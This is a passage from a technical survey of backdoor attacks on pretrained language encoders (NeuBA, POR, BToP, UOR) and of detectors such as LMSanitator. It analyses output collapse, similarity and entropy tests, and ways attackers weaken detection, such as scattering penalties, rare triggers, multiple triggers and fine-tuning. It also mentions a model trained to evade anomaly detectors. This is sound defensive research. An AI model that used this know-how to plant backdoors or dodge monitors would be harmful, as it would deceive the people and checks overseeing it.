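where "dis" really is a distance. This is a slightly different test from S1, which compares the triggered text with the untouched one. Any inserted word moves the output a little, and by comparing insertions with insertions Wei and colleagues separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of inserting something.

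Their other observation used 200 SST-2 sentences, each with and without the same trigger. The clean sentences were scattered over the plot, while the triggered ones gathered at one point:

$$\mathrm{dis}(x_i \oplus t,\, x_j \oplus t) \ll \mathrm{dis}(x_i,\, x_j).$$

The plot alone is weak evidence for this. To draw it, Wei and colleagues reduced 768 coordinates to a few by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the points vary most. Outputs that coincide in those directions could still differ in the others, so the researchers also measured straight-line distances, which include every coordinate, on further models and six classification datasets. These distances support both observations.

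Straight-line distance also reflects differences in length, which cosine similarity ignores. Two outputs that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1 even if one is twice as long, but a linear head can still give them different labels because its offset matters more for the shorter vector. This distinction matters little for the published attacks, since their losses fix the target's length as well as its direction.

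### Entropy as a measure of sameness

To detect the second property during a search, Wei and colleagues use Shannon entropy instead of S2. They put the outputs for a batch of texts into a table with one row per text, and for each coordinate they look at the column of values across the batch. After the column has been turned into probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_B$ that add up to 1, its entropy is

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} q_i \ln q_i.$$

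Entropy is highest when all the probabilities are equal. If every text in the batch has the same output, each column contains one value repeated $B$ times, so every $q_i$ is $1/B$ and $H = \ln B$. High entropy therefore means low diversity here. Wei and colleagues use the negative entropy as their "diversity loss", so a search that minimises it makes the outputs more alike.

Wei and colleagues use batches of 32 texts, so the lowest possible diversity loss is $-\ln 32 = -3.466$, which occurs when all outputs are identical. They accept a candidate only if its loss is below $-3.446$ for most encoders, or $-3.449$ for RoBERTa-base. These thresholds are strict, since both are within 0.02 of the minimum. They also depend on the batch size. With 64 texts, identical outputs give a loss of $-4.159$, so Wei and colleagues advise lowering the threshold for larger batches.

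How much variation the 0.02 allows depends on how the values become probabilities, which Wei and colleagues do not say. The usual choice is the softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each value and divides by the total. For a column whose values vary only slightly, with variance $\sigma^2$, the entropy is then approximately

$$H \approx \ln B - \frac{\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A gap of 0.02 corresponds to a variance of 0.04, or a standard deviation of 0.2. POR's target vectors consist of $+1$s and $-1$s, so a cluster with this spread around such a target would be fairly tight.

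With a softmax, though, the measure would depend on the scale of the outputs. If an encoder's output values were ten times smaller, $\sigma^2$ would be a hundred times smaller, and even very different texts would appear nearly identical. This scale dependence may be one reason why Wei and colleagues found that different architectures need different thresholds. S2 is better for comparing encoders because it does not depend on the scale of the outputs or, except through sampling error, on the batch size.

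### Measuring where the attack acts

An encoder can collapse at one position and look normal at all the others. When POR targets [CLS], for example, S1 and S2 would look normal at the ordinary tokens because POR's training loss keeps those tokens' representations close to normal. To test for BToP, the defender must first add a [MASK] to each test sentence.

Wei and colleagues tested for each attack at the position it targets. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to measure collapse at [CLS], at [MASK], at the ordinary tokens and in the average over the tokens.

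The [CLS] vector is not a reliable substitute for the average. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) compared the two for 1,000 English sentences. They were almost at right angles in DeBERTa and Electra but close in RoBERTa. A right angle suggests that the two vectors carry different information, though it does not prove that they vary independently from text to text. There is therefore no reason to assume that a collapse in one would also appear in the other.

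UOR's attack on named-entity recognition fixes only the vector of the trigger word itself. The clean text has no such word, so S1 is undefined at that position. The defender can instead insert an ordinary word at the same place and compare its vector with the trigger's, as in Wei and colleagues' first observation. S2 also needs a new baseline, because even a clean encoder is likely to give the word "Tuesday" similar vectors in different sentences. The defender should therefore compare the trigger with other repeated words, not with other texts.

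### Encoders whose clean outputs are already close

Clean BERT's baseline of 0.64 is well above zero, and some encoders' outputs lie in a much narrower range of directions. Most published figures are for pairs of random tokens, not for [CLS] vectors, so they only roughly indicate the baseline between whole texts. *Pre-Training a Graph Recurrent Network for Language Representation* (2022) compared the outputs for 5,000 random tokens. Almost all the similarities were positive for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, and RoBERTa's were concentrated between 0.8 and 1. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found higher similarities in XLNet and GPT-2 than in BERT and ELECTRA. It also found that similarities increased towards the upper layers of BERT and XLNet, where users take their vectors from.

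A few coordinates can account for much of the cosine similarity between representations. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measured how much each coordinate contributed to the mean similarity of 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia articles in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In one layer with a mean similarity of 0.885, a single coordinate contributed 76% of it, and in another with a mean of 0.506, one coordinate contributed 88%. The other 767 coordinates may differ a good deal between texts with little effect on the cosine.

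A high baseline can also hide a real collapse. Suppose every clean output is the sum of a vector of length 3, shared by all texts, and a vector of length 1, specific to the text, with all these vectors at right angles to each other. Two clean texts then have a similarity of $9/10 = 0.9$. Suppose a trigger keeps the shared part but replaces the specific part with a new vector of length 1, the same for every text and at right angles to the rest. All triggered outputs are then identical, so S2 is 1. But S1 is 0.9, which looks like the effect of a harmless word, even though the trigger has removed everything that distinguished the texts.

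Subtracting the mean of the clean outputs from every vector solves this problem by removing the shared part. The baseline falls to about 0, S1 falls from 0.9 to about 0, and S2 stays at 1. The correction needs only ordinary text and loses nothing that a linear head could use, because the head can absorb any constant vector into its offset. However, if the trigger's target lies very near the clean mean, the subtraction leaves tiny vectors whose directions are mostly noise, and S2 drops even though the outputs are still close together. This is unlikely for NeuBA and POR, which put their targets far from ordinary outputs.

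Centring still leaves the outputs unevenly spread. *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space* (2021) measured the effect on a pretrained BERT, using the average over all tokens as the sentence vector. On a measure of evenness where 1 means equally spread in all directions, subtracting the mean raised the score from 0.000011 to 0.00011. The vectors' correlation with human judgements of sentence similarity also rose, from 0.54 to 0.60. But the evenness score remained close to zero because a few directions still dominate, and a defender who wants to see the rest has to rescale or remove those too.

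A low mean similarity can also be misleading. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (2021) points out that random words can have a mean similarity near zero even when the outputs are spread very unevenly. S2 has the same problem. If a trigger sent half of all texts to $v$ and the other half to $-v$, the encoder would be using only two outputs, but the positive and negative similarities would cancel. The mean vector $m$ would be zero and S2 would be just below zero. None of the published attacks is designed to do this, but a histogram of the pairwise similarities would reveal it, with one peak at 1 and another at $-1$.

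### Texts rewritten in one style

In a style-based backdoor, the trigger is a writing style instead of a word. The attacker rewrites the whole text, for example in the style of the Bible, and the style activates the backdoor. The representations of these texts can still collapse, even though no fixed string links them. Zhao and colleagues found a mean pairwise similarity of 0.88 for clean texts, 0.89 for texts with a trigger token, and 0.99 for texts rewritten in one style. Going from 0.88 to 0.99 reduces the variance by a factor of about 12, although rounding of the means alone could put the factor anywhere from 8 to 25.

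They take this as a sign that style-based backdoors are easy to detect, but that conclusion depends on which encoder they used, and they do not name it. It does not seem to be the backdoored BERT from their earlier measurements, where clean texts had a similarity of 0.69 and triggered ones 0.99. Here, texts with a trigger token had a similarity of 0.89, against 0.88 without one, which is what we would expect from an encoder with no backdoor for that token.

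The 0.99 has two possible explanations. The encoder may contain a backdoor for the style, in which case the number reflects a collapse. Or the encoder may be clean, and the rewritten texts may be more alike simply because they share archaic words and sentence patterns. Zhao and colleagues report that the rewritten texts share almost no words with the originals, which fits both explanations. They also report that rewriting moves the encoder's output a long way, but a clean encoder's output might well move that far when almost every word of a text has changed.

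S1 helps little here because a rewritten text is not just the original with a trigger added. A better test would run the same rewritten texts through a trusted encoder of the same type. If their similarity is 0.99 there too, it comes from the texts. If it is close to 0.88, the suspect encoder has learned to treat the style as a signal. Until someone reports that comparison, the 0.99 is weak evidence about backdoors.

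### Other things called collapse

Neural collapse is one of three other uses of the word that are easy to confuse with this one. It occurs when a classifier is trained long past the point where it stops making mistakes on its training data, and it then gives almost the same last-layer vector to all training examples of one class. In a spam filter, the vectors of all spam messages would come together, and so would those of all legitimate messages, even without a trigger. Inserting a word would leave S1 high. A defender who measured S2 only on spam would get a value near 1, and would need to check the baseline on the same messages, which would be just as high.

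Dimensional collapse means that an encoder's outputs use only a few of the available dimensions. For example, outputs with 768 coordinates might vary in only ten independent directions. The collapse affects all inputs, but different texts can still get clearly different vectors. It is an accidental defect of training and is closely related to the crowding that raises the baseline.

The third use comes from the title of *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a defence against backdoors in large generative language models. Lin and colleagues take a model that may contain an unknown backdoor and plant two more. In one experiment, the attacker's trigger was "Current year: 2024" and the defenders' were "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". An extra loss pulls the last-layer vectors for the two planted triggers together, and Lin and colleagues found that the vectors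 for the unknown trigger moved to the same region. They then fine-tuned the model to respond normally to the planted triggers, which largely removed the unknown backdoor too. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) lists the method among those that repair a model by fine-tuning.

In this method, the defender deliberately brings the vectors of different triggers together, whereas the attacks on text encoders keep them far apart.

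## Whether a universal backdoor needs collapse

NeuBA, POR, BToP and UOR all train the encoder's outputs to collapse when a trigger is present. Collapse may be unavoidable for a backdoor that has to work on any task, or it may just be the easiest way to build one. If it is unavoidable, a defender can rule out a universal backdoor by showing that the encoder's outputs never collapse. Otherwise, a later attacker could build one without collapse.

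### The argument for necessity

1. The attacker does not know the head.
2. The head sees only the encoder's output vector.
3. To get one label for all triggered texts from an unknown head, the encoder must therefore give them vectors that almost any head would treat alike.
4. Only vectors that lie close together meet this condition, so control over the label requires collapse.

The conclusion applies to targeted control, where a trigger sends every text to the same label. In an untargeted attack, the attacker only wants wrong answers, so the triggered texts don't have to share a label.

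### What the attacker knows about the head

Shen and colleagues point out that heads differ with the user's data and fine-tuning as well as with their random starting values. The first premise is therefore convincing for an encoder that anyone might use for anything. It is less convincing if the attacker can influence what people use the encoder for. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who uploads an encoder and claims it is optimised for spam detection. This attacker doesn't know the exact head, but can expect it to respond to whatever distinguishes spam from ordinary mail. The triggered texts then have to agree in those respects but can differ in all others.

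A backdoor can work without leaving a clear trace in the model's internal vectors if the attacker knows exactly what behaviour they want. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), a language model trained to evade detectors that look for such traces behaved as intended in 100 of 100 cases, while the detectors' performance fell.

So the argument weakens as the range of likely tasks narrows. Queries to the finished service do not weaken it in the same way, because by then the attacker can still pick a trigger but can't change the outputs.

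### What the head can see

The second premise holds even when later training changes the encoder's outputs. The head may then receive a different vector from the one the attacker trained, but that vector is still its only source of information about the text.

Some users let the head read several tokens or layers. A constant vector at one position would then not be enough to fix the label, because the head could still pick up differences between texts from the other vectors. The attacker would have to control all of the vectors, or at least enough to outweigh the rest, so the backdoor would need more collapse than it would against a head that reads a single vector.

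### How tight the cluster has to be

A trigger can control the label even if the encoder's outputs for texts containing it are not identical. A head gives the same label to every vector in a decision region, so even a loose cluster of outputs works if it lies inside one region. But the attacker doesn't know where the boundaries will be, so a tighter cluster is more reliable.

A simple model gives an idea of how much safer. Suppose the head has two classes, separated by a flat boundary that passes through the origin in a random direction. Two output vectors at an angle $t$ span a plane, and the boundary cuts that plane along a line. All directions of the line are equally likely, and they cover half a turn, or $\pi$. The line passes between the two vectors for a range of directions of size $t$, so

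$$P(\text{different labels}) = \frac{t}{\pi}.$$

These are the results for the cosine similarities that Zhao and colleagues measured in a backdoored BERT:

| Pair of texts | Cosine similarity | Angle | Chance of different labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two texts with a trigger | 0.9908 | 7.8° | 4% |
| Two clean texts | 0.6876 | 46.6° | 26% |
| The same text with and without a trigger | 0.0844 | 85.2° | 47% |

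Two triggered texts would almost always get the same label, while two clean texts would get different labels about a quarter of the time. A trigger would change a text's label in 47% of cases.

The 4% disagreement rate for pairs also limits how many individual texts can get the less common label. If a share $p$ of the triggered texts gets that label, two of them disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at least $p$ because $p$ is at most one half. So, averaged over random heads, at most about 4% of the triggered texts would get the less common label. The true share in this model is probably smaller, since a few stray texts can lower the mean similarity.

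The model also gives a rough requirement for targeted control. Suppose a trigger has to give at least 95% of texts the same label under nearly every head. Two triggered texts can then receive different labels at most $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of the time, which corresponds to an angle of 17 degrees. If all pairs are about equally similar, S2, the similarity between texts with the same trigger, must be at least 0.96. If the trigger only has to give 90% of texts the same label, 0.84 is enough. Control weakens gradually as the cluster spreads, with no sharp threshold.

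### Trained heads are not random

These percentages illustrate the argument and do not predict how a real classifier would behave. A good head for a balanced two-class task divides clean texts roughly in half, so two random clean texts get different labels about 50% of the time, not 26%. It does this by moving the boundary into the middle of the clean outputs and rotating it to separate the classes.

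The model can include this shift if the random boundary passes through the mean of the clean outputs instead of the origin. Two clean texts then fall on opposite sides about half the time. For triggered texts, the figures from Zhao and colleagues imply a similarity of about 0.994 after subtracting the clean mean, so two of them would fall on opposite sides about 3.5% of the time. A realistic offset therefore increases the contrast between clean and triggered texts.

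The effect of turning the boundary is harder to predict, because the head is trained only on clean texts, which lie far from the triggered ones. If the small remaining differences between triggered texts lie along the difference between the classes, a trained head will split those texts more often than a random one would. If the differences lie in other directions, it will hardly split the texts at all. More classes mean more boundaries, and a head with hidden layers can have curved ones. The real figure could be above or below 4%.

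A trigger could also produce one label without making the texts' outputs any less spread out, by adding the same long vector to every output. A linear head would give all the texts the same label if the added vector outweighed the differences between them. But S2 would still be high, because the outputs would have high cosine similarity even though the straight-line distances between them had not shrunk. For example, if the shared part has length 5 and each text's own part has length 1, with all of them at right angles, the cosine similarity between two texts is $25/26$, or 0.96. For a linear head, then, the argument seems to hold for collapse as S2 measures it, but not for every other measure.

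### Wrong answers without a chosen label

In the random-boundary model, the chance that a trigger changes a text's label depends only on the angle between the encoder's outputs for that text with and without the trigger. S1 measures this angle, and S2 has no effect on the chance. If the trigger turned each text's output by 90 degrees, each in a different direction, half the labels in a two-class task would still change. In a task with four equally common classes, random labels would be wrong three quarters of the time.

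Several triggers do more damage than one. Suppose an attacker has six, and each changes the label of 47% of texts independently of the others. At least one would then work on $1 - 0.53^6$, or 98%, of texts. Under the any-trigger rule of Wei and colleagues, a very high ASR is therefore possible in principle without any collapse.

This would be good enough for some attackers. In a two-class spam filter, the only wrong label for a spam message is the one the spammer wants. A spammer who can send a message in six versions and see which one arrives doesn't need a trigger that works on every message. Without collapse, though, the spammer can't reliably predict whether a trigger will work, since one that worked yesterday may fail on today's message. This is a more serious problem in a task with many classes, where the attacker may want a particular class and a random wrong answer is rarely that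 one.

### LMSanitator's scattering test

Wei and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker tries to avoid collapse. They trained backdoored RoBERTa-base encoders with a penalty on similarity between the outputs of texts with the same trigger, and varied the penalty's weight. For POR and BToP, they made 30 models at each weight, ran their detector, LMSanitator, on them, and used P-tuning v2 to build classifiers for the four AG News topics.

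They also measured a targeted success rate, the probability that a trigger produces its own label. They determined that label by giving the classifier the trigger alone.

| Attack | Penalty weight | Accuracy on clean text | ASR | Targeted success rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POR | 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| POR | 5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| POR | 6 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
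| POR | 7 | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| POR | 10 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| BToP | 10 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| BToP | 60 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| BToP | 70 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| BToP | 80 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| BToP | 100 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

Targeted control and detectability fall together within a narrow range of penalty weights. For POR, almost all of the change happens between weights 5 and 7. No setting combines strong targeted control with a low detection rate, as we would expect if the necessity argument is correct. Wei and colleagues also expected this, and describe the penalty as turning a targeted attack into an untargeted one.

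The untargeted damage lasts longer. For POR at weight 7, at least one trigger still causes an error on 41% of texts. LMSanitator flags only one model in 30 at that weight, so a detector that relies on collapse would miss nearly all of these encoders.

Averages like these could mislead if only the detected models were harmful. At weight 6 for POR, 15 models were detected and 15 were not. Even if every detected model had an ASR of 1, the undetected ones would need to average 0.56 to bring the overall mean to 0.78, so they must have been harmful too. They may have had no targeted control, though, because the detected models alone could account for its mean of 0.38. At weight 7, the single detected model can't account for the mean of 0.18, so the others must have kept some targeted control, but only about 0.15 on average.

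At the heaviest weights, there may be little of the backdoor left to detect. If the triggered outputs were scattered at random over the four topics, about 75% of the labels would be wrong. The measured ASR is only 21% for POR and 17% for BToP, even though it allows for several triggers. The classifiers also mislabel 15% and 18% of clean texts at these weights. Wei and colleagues do not specify whether the ASR includes texts that were already misclassified. If it does, the triggers cause almost no additional errors. Even if it doesn't, they cause far fewer errors than random outputs would. The encoder had probably largely stopped responding to the triggers, which is an easy way to satisfy the penalty because its ordinary outputs are already diverse. If so, the zero detection rates in these rows are not much of a success for the attacker.

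The penalty also lowers accuracy on clean text. In the main experiments by Wei and colleagues, a clean RoBERTa-base scored 92.6% on AG News with P-tuning v2. The POR encoders at weight 7 scored 88%. A user who knew the usual score might notice the gap, but would more likely suspect a poor encoder than a backdoored one.

The detection rate measures collapse only indirectly, and Wei and colleagues report neither S1 nor S2 for these models. LMSanitator accepts a candidate only if the outputs are nearly identical, so it could reject a looser cluster that would still be obvious to someone who knew the trigger. The targeted success rate may also be too low, because the label for a trigger alone can differ from the label for a text that contains it. Du and colleagues noticed this mismatch, which seems more likely when the outputs depend on the rest of the text.

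### Keeping triggered texts near clean ones

In a companion test, Wei and colleagues penalised the distance between triggered and clean outputs. This limits how far a trigger can move a text's output, so it should reduce untargeted damage as well as targeted control. As the penalty's weight increased, POR's ASR fell from 1.00 to 0.09, its targeted success rate from 0.99 to 0.05, and its detection rate from 1.00 to 0. Accuracy on clean text stayed between 0.91 and 0.92.

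At one intermediate weight, the ASR was 0.40, nearly the same as the 0.41 in the scattering test, but LMSanitator detected 60% of these models, compared with 3% of the scattered ones. So scattering the outputs hid the backdoor from this detector much better than keeping them near the clean outputs.

The penalty had less effect on BToP. Even at the heaviest weight, the ASR was 0.84, the targeted success rate 0.61 and the detection rate 0.77. Wei and colleagues suspect that the effect differs because the attacks measure the distance to their target vectors differently.

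A missed detection does not prove that there was no collapse. In one of the lighter BToP settings, LMSanitator found 27 of the 30 models, while the mean targeted success rate was 0.99. The three models it missed must therefore have had an average targeted success rate of at least 0.85. If the necessity argument is right, their outputs had collapsed and the search failed to detect the collapse.

### The three variants in *Patronus*

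Zhao and colleagues modified NeuBA and POR in three ways and fine-tuned the resulting BERT-base encoders on four tasks. The first modification keeps triggered outputs close to clean ones, the second spreads out the outputs of texts that share a trigger, and the third makes the outputs for different triggers resemble each other. With NeuBA, all three had a low attack success rate (ASR). With POR, only the third kept a high ASR.

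That is the only variant that leaves the collapse for each trigger in place. With POR-1 and no defence, its ASR was 88% on a Twitter dataset for detecting toxic posts, 100% on AG News, 99.7% on Yelp reviews and 63% on Enron spam. POR-2 gave nearly the same results. However, six triggers with similar outputs give the attacker little more choice of label than one, a drawback that ASR doesn't measure. Zhao and colleagues' own search also still found most of the triggers, with an overall recall of 91.67%.

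The NeuBA results are weak evidence that a universal backdoor needs collapse, because the unmodified attack was already weak, with an ASR between 24% and 35% on the same four tasks. Unmodified POR-1 scored between 59% and 98%, so the changes probably did cause its failure in the other two variants. This agrees with the tests by Wei and colleagues and extends the result to BERT and full fine-tuning.

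The attack success rate (ASR) that Zhao and colleagues report does not show whether untargeted damage also survives fine-tuning. They define it as the share of triggered texts that the model assigns to the target label, which may leave out other errors. They also give no detection results for the two variants that failed.

### A similar test on image and text encoders

*Assimilation Matters* (2025) describes a detector for vision-language encoders that looks for unusual similarity between the features of triggered inputs. To test it, the researchers penalised this similarity during backdoor training, producing 75 models at each penalty weight. The attack success rate stayed above 97.5% at every weight. At a weight of 1.0, the detector still found 97.5% of the backdoored models.

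The attack still worked and could still be detected, as was the case at the lightest weights in the scattering test on RoBERTa. The penalty was most likely too light to remove the similarity, so the result doesn't show that an attack on these encoders can succeed without that similarity. A much heavier penalty might cause the same sharp fall in both rates, or it might show that image and text encoders behave differently.

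## What later training does to the collapse

A mail provider can measure S1 and S2 on the encoder it downloads, but its spam filter will use that encoder after further training. Training could leave the collapse intact, loosen it, or move the whole cluster of triggered outputs. If the cluster moves without spreading out, S2 stays high, but a stored copy of the old target vector no longer matches the outputs.

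### Why fine-tuning rarely corrects a rare trigger

Fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights $\theta$ in many small steps of the form

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \ell\big(g(f_\theta(x)),\, y\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\ell$ the loss on one example, and the sum covers a batch of labelled texts. If no training text contains the trigger, the encoder's output for triggered text has no influence on the loss, so nothing pushes that output back towards normal. The trigger's own embedding gets no gradient at all. The layers above it do change, since every text passes through them, but any damage to the backdoor is a side effect.

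Later training can undo the collapse if the trigger occurs in the training data. Suppose 100 training messages contain it, half of them spam. A collapsed encoder gives all 100 the same vector, so the head can do no better than assign each label a probability of one half, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per message. A message that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence has a loss of only 0.01. The 100 messages therefore produce large gradients until the encoder's output depends on their content.

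For this reason, Zhang and colleagues chose rare triggers for NeuBA, such as "≈" and "⊗" for BERT. To test the idea, they linked every token to the 500 tokens with the most similar embeddings and sorted tokens into four levels. Level 1 tokens occur in the fine-tuning data, level 2 tokens are their neighbours, and levels 3 and 4 lie further out. They drew six triggers at random from each level. Level 1 triggers had a much lower ASR than the others, below 20% on Enron spam. As the level increased, the average ASR rose and its variance fell.

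The missing gradient on the trigger's own embedding can't explain the whole pattern, because tokens at levels 2, 3 and 4 are all absent from the data. The rest probably comes from the shared layers, where training on a common token also affects tokens with similar embeddings. So an attacker needs a trigger unlike anything in the user's data, and has to choose it without seeing that data.

These levels describe single tokens, but many triggers consist of several. Wei and colleagues note that BERT splits "cf" into "c" and "##f". This combination is rare, but both pieces occur in ordinary words, so fine-tuning can change their embeddings even if "cf" itself never appears.

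Raising the learning rate during fine-tuning can also weaken the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues normally fine-tuned BERT at $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for five passes over the data. When they raised the rate, the ASR fell significantly on all three text tasks. Larger steps move the shared layers further, so they can damage the backdoor even if the trigger never appears in the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues mention raising the rate as a possible defence but found that it may also hurt performance on clean text.

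A defender who knows the triggers can supply the missing gradient. Zhao and colleagues did this by adding copies of the training texts that contained the triggers but kept the correct labels. On SST-2, the ASR of POR-1 fell from 100% to 7.7%, about the same as the 8.0% for a clean BERT. In their plot of a POR-backdoored model after this training, triggered texts still lay apart from clean ones but now formed separate groups by class. The trigger apparently still moved the outputs but no longer erased the text's content.

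### A frozen encoder keeps the target vector

Prompt-tuning leaves the encoder's weights alone, so its outputs for triggered text should stay close to the target vector. LMSanitator uses this to monitor a finished classifier. It stores the target vectors that its search has found and compares each new output $o$ with each stored vector $v$ by counting how many of their $d$ coordinates have the same sign:

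$$r = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{n=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{sign}(o_n) = \mathrm{sign}(v_n)\}.$$

In most of their experiments, Wei and colleagues found a match rate $r$ above 0.9 for triggered text and below 0.7 for clean text. They recommend raising an alarm when $r$ is above 0.8, which for a base-size encoder means at least 615 of 768 coordinates matching. Comparing signs allows for some drift, because a coordinate with a target of $+1$ keeps matching unless the output there falls below zero.

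Wei and colleagues also calculate the chance of a false alarm. If each sign of a clean output matched the target independently with probability one half, the chance would be $1.1 \times 10^{-66}$. But they add that an attacker who knew the usual signs of clean outputs could choose a target that matches each coordinate with a probability of up to 0.75. The signs are therefore partly predictable, as one would expect from encoders whose outputs share a common direction. With a probability of 0.75, the chance of a false alarm rises to $5.2 \times 10^{-4}$ if the coordinates are still treated as independent. The measured rates are better evidence, and Wei and colleagues report no false alarms at the 0.8 threshold.

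The matching works less well in some cases, such as POR in RoBERTa-large on a five-grade Yelp task, where the match rates of triggered texts were scattered and monitoring reduced the ASR only from 86.7% to 23.6%. That classifier used P-tuning v2, whose extra parameters act inside the network. Monitoring brought the ASR below 5% in 50 of the 72 combinations of attack, encoder and task. For this test, Wei and colleagues gave the monitor any planted vectors that the search had missed, so the result measures only the matching step.

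Without monitoring, the ASR exceeded 99% in 20 of 24 combinations with P-tuning but in only 19 of 48 with P-tuning v2. Wei and colleagues conclude that P-tuning is more vulnerable. However, they tested P-tuning only with BToP and P-tuning v2 only with NeuBA and POR, so much of the difference could be due to the attacks.

### More training data, weaker triggers

The most direct comparison of frozen and changing encoders uses one attack and one task. Wei and colleagues planted POR in RoBERTa-base and trained AG News classifiers on data sets of increasing size. As the training set grew, the ASR gradually declined with fine-tuning but stayed high with prompt-tuning. They attribute the decline to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier behaviour as it learns something new. They also cite Shen and colleagues, who found that POR's triggers become much less effective once the training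 set exceeds 32,000 examples.

Wei and colleagues also used t-SNE to plot the outputs of the models trained on 6,000 examples. The prompt-tuned model's outputs lay close to the target vector, and the fine-tuned model's outputs lay far from it. Because t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, the plot is reasonable evidence that the fine-tuned outputs had left the neighbourhood of the target, but it can't show how far they had moved. They would still count as collapsed if they formed a tight cluster in a new place.

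The 32,000 examples are not a general limit. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored BERT models on nine tasks, with three passes over the data and no defence:

| Task | Training examples | ASR, clean BERT | ASR, NeuBA | ASR, POR-1 | ASR, POR-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lingspam | 2,603 | 4.12% | 40.88% | 98.45% | 98.11% |
| SST-5 | 8,544 | 25.29% | 74.46% | 100.00% | 99.98% |
| OLID | 11,916 | 30.90% | 87.89% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
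| IMDB | 22,500 | 9.25% | 11.15% | 99.53% | 99.67% |
| Enron | 24,944 | 0.39% | 31.46% | 58.55% | 35.37% |
| SST-2 | 60,614 | 8.02% | 75.92% | 100.00% | 99.55% |
| Twitter | 69,632 | 7.36% | 26.85% | 98.28% | 99.65% |
| AG News | 108,000 | 5.62% | 34.75% | 78.02% | 91.39% |
| Yelp | 585,000 | 12.13% | 23.80% | 80.07% | 95.43% |

Clean BERT's rate is above zero because an ordinary model also makes mistakes, so an attack has succeeded only to the extent that its rate exceeds clean BERT's.

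NeuBA worked fairly well on SST-2 but barely at all on IMDB, where its 11.15% is less than two points above the floor. IMDB has just over a third as many training examples as SST-2, so a larger training set can't explain the difference. IMDB's reviews are much longer than SST-2's sentences, which could weaken a trigger's effect, but POR-1 still reached 99.53% on IMDB. Over the nine tasks, NeuBA's success above the floor tended to be lower for larger training sets (rank correlation about $-0.45$), but nine tasks are too few to support a firm conclusion.

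POR survived far more training. POR-2 still had an ASR of 95% after fine-tuning on 585,000 Yelp reviews. Its weak result was on Enron, with fewer than 25,000 examples. Enron emails took several insertions to flip in Shen and colleagues' tests, so a trigger may often fail to take effect in them, whatever fine-tuning does. (Lingspam emails took even more, though, and POR did very well there.)

These rates for NeuBA are much lower than those in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. The amount of training probably doesn't explain the difference, since both groups used the same learning rate and their settings work out to between 10,000 and 12,000 updates on SST-2. Zhang and colleagues' best-trigger counting is one likely reason, and the planted backdoors may also have differed in strength from the start.

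Part of the difference between NeuBA and POR may come from where they store the link to the target vector. BERT has a small layer, the pooler, between the [CLS] vector and the head. When Zhang and colleagues reset the pooler to random values before fine-tuning on SST-2, NeuBA's ASR fell from 100.0% to 58.0% for the positive label and from 93.0% to 7.2% for the negative one. Zhao and colleagues tested resets of the pooler, the last layer, or both. On SST-2, resetting lowered NeuBA's ASR from 75.9% to 39.7%, while POR-1's stayed at 99.0%. NeuBA's link seems to lie mostly at the top of the network and POR's deeper, which fits the attention that Shen and colleagues observed from the seventh layer upwards. Fine-tuning could more easily overwrite a link close to the head, though neither reset experiment tests this.

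### Does parameter shift defeat detection?

Zhao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning makes defences based on the encoder's outputs ineffective. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which shifts the outputs, so a fingerprint recorded from the original encoder no longer matches. They call this the parameter shift problem and search for trigger words instead, because a trigger word stays the same when the weights change.

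The premise is plausible, but they infer the shift rather than measure it. They report no distances between outputs before and after fine-tuning, and they do not test stored target vectors on a fine-tuned model. Their comparison with LMSanitator concerns the search for triggers in the encoder and uses a version they rebuilt to search for words. The best evidence for their objection is the plot by Wei and colleagues, who designed their monitor for prompt-tuning because frozen weights keep the outputs close to the target.

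Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the collapse can survive fine-tuning. In their plot of a backdoored BERT on SST-2, apparently made after fine-tuning, the triggered texts still form their own cluster, and the model assigns the whole cluster to the target label. A fingerprint recorded before fine-tuning could still be useless if the cluster has moved as a whole. In that case, a defender who knows the trigger could insert it into a few texts, run them through the fine-tuned model and record the new vector, which a defender with only the old vector could not do. This is a good reason to look for the trigger itself, at least when the user plans to fine-tune.

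Someone with a backdoored encoder and its triggers could easily measure the shift by running the same few hundred sentences through the encoder before and after fine-tuning. The similarity between the old and new triggered outputs would show how far the cluster had moved, and S2 would show whether it had spread out. An ASR can't distinguish movement from spreading, because a head trained along with the encoder can give a cluster one label wherever it lies.

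The objection therefore applies to monitoring a fine-tuned model with vectors recorded before fine-tuning, but not to scanning the downloaded encoder, whose weights haven't changed since the attacker released it. Zhao and colleagues themselves search the encoder for triggers before fine-tuning and confirm each candidate by the S1 and S2 of its outputs. If the scan finds a backdoor, the user can discard the encoder without fine-tuning it.

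A clean result is less conclusive, since *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina et al., 2026) describes a backdoor in image encoders that becomes active only after fine-tuning. The attacker must be able to anticipate the kind of task.

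## Searching for collapse when the trigger is unknown

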